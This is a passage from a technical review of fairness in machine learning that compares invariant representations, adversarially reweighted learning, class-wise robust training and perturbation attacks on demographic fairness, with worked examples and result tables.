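*Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?* (Parikh, Petersen and colleagues, 2026) explains part of this failure to transfer. A representation with the same distribution in every group can lose that property when base rates change, but one aligned across groups within each outcome stays aligned if the distribution of inputs for each combination of group and outcome doesn't change.

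In the earlier example, R has a certain value for 50% of the people who repay and 20% of those who default, whatever their sex. If half of the men and half of the women repay, 35% of each group have this value, so it contains no information about sex. In a new market where only 30% of women repay, the share among women falls to 29%. R now contains information about sex, although neither the encoder nor the behaviour of people with a given outcome has changed. A classifier on R still satisfies equalized odds, but no longer satisfies demographic parity.

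Parikh and colleagues confirmed this by training on data with equal base rates and testing on data with increasingly different rates. With overall alignment, the parity gap grew from 2 to 19 points. With alignment within each outcome, the parity gap grew from 1 to 32 points, but the equalized odds gap stayed small, going from 5 to 3.

They also compared both kinds of alignment on data with unequal base rates, after removing half of the positive examples from one group. Instead of a discriminator, the results below use fair normalizing flows, which learn reversible transformations that make the groups' distributions match. Gaps are in percentage points:

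| | AUC: none | AUC: overall | AUC: within outcome | Equalized odds gap: none | Overall | Within outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 0.89 | 0.79 | 0.86 | 28 | 40 | 8 |
| Dutch census | 0.90 | 0.71 | 0.89 | 5 | 31 | 3 |
| COMPAS | 0.71 | 0.64 | 0.69 | 15 | 11 | 4 |
| X-rays, fluid in the lungs | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.83 | 10 | 5 | 2 |

The paper concludes that there is no reason to prefer overall alignment. That is convincing for equalized odds, but a lender that wants demographic parity does have a reason to prefer it. Overall alignment sometimes widened the equalized odds gap, but it narrowed the gap on COMPAS and on both X-ray tasks, which is consistent with the good results of DANN.

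Parikh and colleagues suspect that methods like DANN have helped because they remove only some of the group information, which mildly constrains the network. None of the methods they tested removed it completely. After alignment, probes could still recover sex from the X-ray features in the table with an AUC of about 0.6, down from 0.98. By contrast, *Towards Fair Medical AI* (2025) reports that adversarial training removed sex and age from CT scan features without harming predictions of lung cancer risk.

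Giving the discriminator Y is therefore the safer design when base rates will differ from those in training. It doesn't protect against shifts that change the input data for people with the same group and outcome, as happens when a new X-ray machine changes how a disease looks or when women at the new hospital arrive with more advanced disease than men.

### Adversarially reweighted learning

All of these methods need to know or estimate each person's group during training. Lahoti, Beutel and colleagues (2020), in *Fairness without Demographics through Adversarially Reweighted Learning*, do without it. In their method, ARL, the second network doesn't guess anyone's group. It receives a record and its label, and learns to give more weight to the kinds of examples that the classifier gets wrong. The objective is

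min over the classifier, max over the adversary: Σ λ_i ℓ_i,

where ℓ_i is the classifier's loss on example i. The adversary outputs a number f_i between 0 and 1, and the weight is

λ_i = 1 + n f_i / Σ f_j

for n examples. If four applicants get outputs of 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.7, their weights are 1.4, 1.4, 1.4 and 3.8. The 1 in the formula keeps every example in play, and the division stops the adversary from raising all the weights without limit.

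ARL is designed to maximize performance for the worst-served group, not to equalize performance across groups, so it can score badly on parity. In tests by Liang and colleagues, it widened the parity gap on the celebrity photographs from 13.2 to 29.1 points.

The adversary can help a group it has never been told about only if the other columns and the label reveal something about membership. In the experiments it was linear, so it could pick out broad regions of the data but not single examples. Lahoti and colleagues compared it with distributionally robust optimization (DRO), an earlier method that concentrates on whichever examples have the highest loss. The table gives AUCs averaged over ten runs:

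| | Ordinary, overall | ARL, overall | DRO, overall | Ordinary, worst group | ARL, worst group | DRO, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 0.898 | 0.907 | 0.899 | 0.867 | 0.881 | 0.869 |
| Law school admissions | 0.813 | 0.823 | 0.709 | 0.790 | 0.798 | 0.683 |
| COMPAS | 0.748 | 0.743 | 0.699 | 0.674 | 0.658 | 0.616 |

ARL helped a little on the first two datasets, both overall and for the worst group. On COMPAS, it did slightly worse than ordinary training. One likely reason is that the COMPAS data gave the adversary little information about group membership. A linear model predicted sex from the other COMPAS columns and the label with 78% accuracy, no better than always guessing "man". On Adult, it reached 84%, compared with 67% for always guessing "man".

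The other reason that Lahoti and colleagues give is noise in the COMPAS labels. ARL can't distinguish between a correct label that the classifier has failed to learn and a false label that the classifier is right to contradict. Suppose 90 of 100 similar applicants would repay, but 20 of those 90 are wrongly labelled "defaulted", so the records show 70 repayments. Ordinary training predicts 70%. A "defaulted" label then has a loss of 1.20 and a "repaid" label only 0.36, so an adversary that can single out these applicants raises the weight of the defaults until both labels have the same loss, at a prediction of 50%. That is 40 points below the true rate, twice the error of ordinary training. FR-Train instead lowers the weight of examples that look unlike clean data.

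False labels scattered at random do less harm, because a linear adversary can't pick them out. Lahoti and colleagues tested only random noise, on the Adult dataset. ARL did about as well as DRO until 20% of the labels were false, after which DRO's performance fell substantially. ARL also got worse with noise, and an attack concentrated on one group, like the one in the FR-Train experiments, would probably hurt it more. *FAIR* (Petrović, Nikolić and colleagues, 2020) combines re-weighting with adversarial training that, unlike ARL, uses the sensitive attribute.

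### Robust training that favours the easy classes

Training on perturbed inputs, the security sense of "adversarial training", can itself create unfairness. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *To be Robust or to be Fair*, trained networks on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten equally large classes. At each step an attacker changes every pixel by up to 8 of its 255 brightness levels, looking for the change that most increases the loss, and the network learns from the altered image. The resulting error rates were:

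| | Cats | Cars |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training, original images | 11.3% | 1.8% |
| Robust training, original images | 34.8% | 6.1% |
| Ordinary training, attacked images | 100% | 100% |
| Robust training, attacked images | 82.7% | 34.3% |

The robust network correctly classified roughly 67% of cars and 17% of cats under attack. Robust training raised accuracy under attack for both classes, but cats gained far less than cars and lost much more accuracy on ordinary images.

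Xu and colleagues explain this with two bell-shaped classes, one more spread out than the other. For example, if an easy class is centred at −2 with a standard deviation of 1, and a hard class is centred at 2 with a standard deviation of 2, the best threshold between them is −0.34. It misclassifies 5% of the easy class and 12% of the hard one. If an attacker can move every point by up to 1 towards the other class, the centres are effectively at −1 and 1. The best threshold then moves to 0.24, further into the hard class, and the errors on unaltered data become 1% and 19%.

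Their remedy, Fair Robust Learning, sets a limit on how far any class's error may exceed the average. It splits the error under attack into two parts: mistakes on the original image, and correct answers that the attack can overturn. When a class has too many mistakes of the first kind, the method raises its weight in the loss. For the second kind, more weight didn't help enough, because it mostly exchanged one kind of error for the other within the class. The method can instead train that class against larger perturbations. With the limit set at 5 points:

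| | Original images, average error | Original images, worst class | Attacked images, average error | Attacked images, worst class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard robust training | 15.5% | 33.8% | 56.4% | 82.7% |
| Higher weights | 16.0% | 22.5% | 57.6% | 73.3% |
| Larger perturbations | 16.9% | 24.9% | 51.9% | 75.5% |
| Both | 17.0% | 26.8% | 52.7% | 69.5% |

Using both raised the worst class's accuracy under attack from 17% to 31% but lowered average accuracy on original images by 1.5 points.

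Later methods also work class by class. *Towards Class-wise Fair Adversarial Training via Anti-Bias Soft Label Distillation* (2025) and *FERD* (2025) transfer robustness from one network to another while trying to even it out between classes. *GF-Score* (2026) measures differences in robustness between classes in trained networks, without having to attack them.

The groups here are the classes themselves, such as "cat", so training a classifier to hide the group from a discriminator would also hide the label it has to predict. The findings apply to demographic groups only by analogy, if one group's cases are harder to classify than another's.

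### Attacks on fairness between demographic groups

*To be Robust and to be Fair* (Chai and Wang, 2023) studies perturbations that directly target demographic fairness. The attacker alters inputs to raise the scores of the favoured group and lower those of the other. On celebrity photographs, a small perturbation widened the gap in true positive rates between young and old people from 3 points on the original images to 86.

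If the lender's classifier favours men, this attack pushes men who default towards approval and women who repay towards refusal. An ordinary attack on accuracy does the same to these applicants, so training against one also protects against the other. For men who repay and women who default, the two attacks push in opposite directions. Chai and Wang prove bounds that link the two kinds of robustness for these applicants too, but the bounds are useful only if the other group contains similar applicants. Their method trains on inputs perturbed to cause errors and adds a limit on the fairness gap.

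A fairness constraint alone may make a classifier easier to fool. Tran, Zhu and colleagues (2022), in *Fairness Increases Adversarial Vulnerability*, find this effect in image classifiers and trace it to how far each group lies from the decision boundary. If a constraint moves the boundary closer to many people in one group, smaller changes to the input are enough to reverse the classifier's decisions about them.

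Chai and Wang's method has no group discriminator, but one that receives the classifier's predictions on perturbed inputs could replace the fairness limit. It would penalize any group information left in those predictions. The discriminator would have to adapt to both the classifier and the perturbations, which change whenever the classifier does, so training would probably be even less stable than in ordinary adversarial debiasing.
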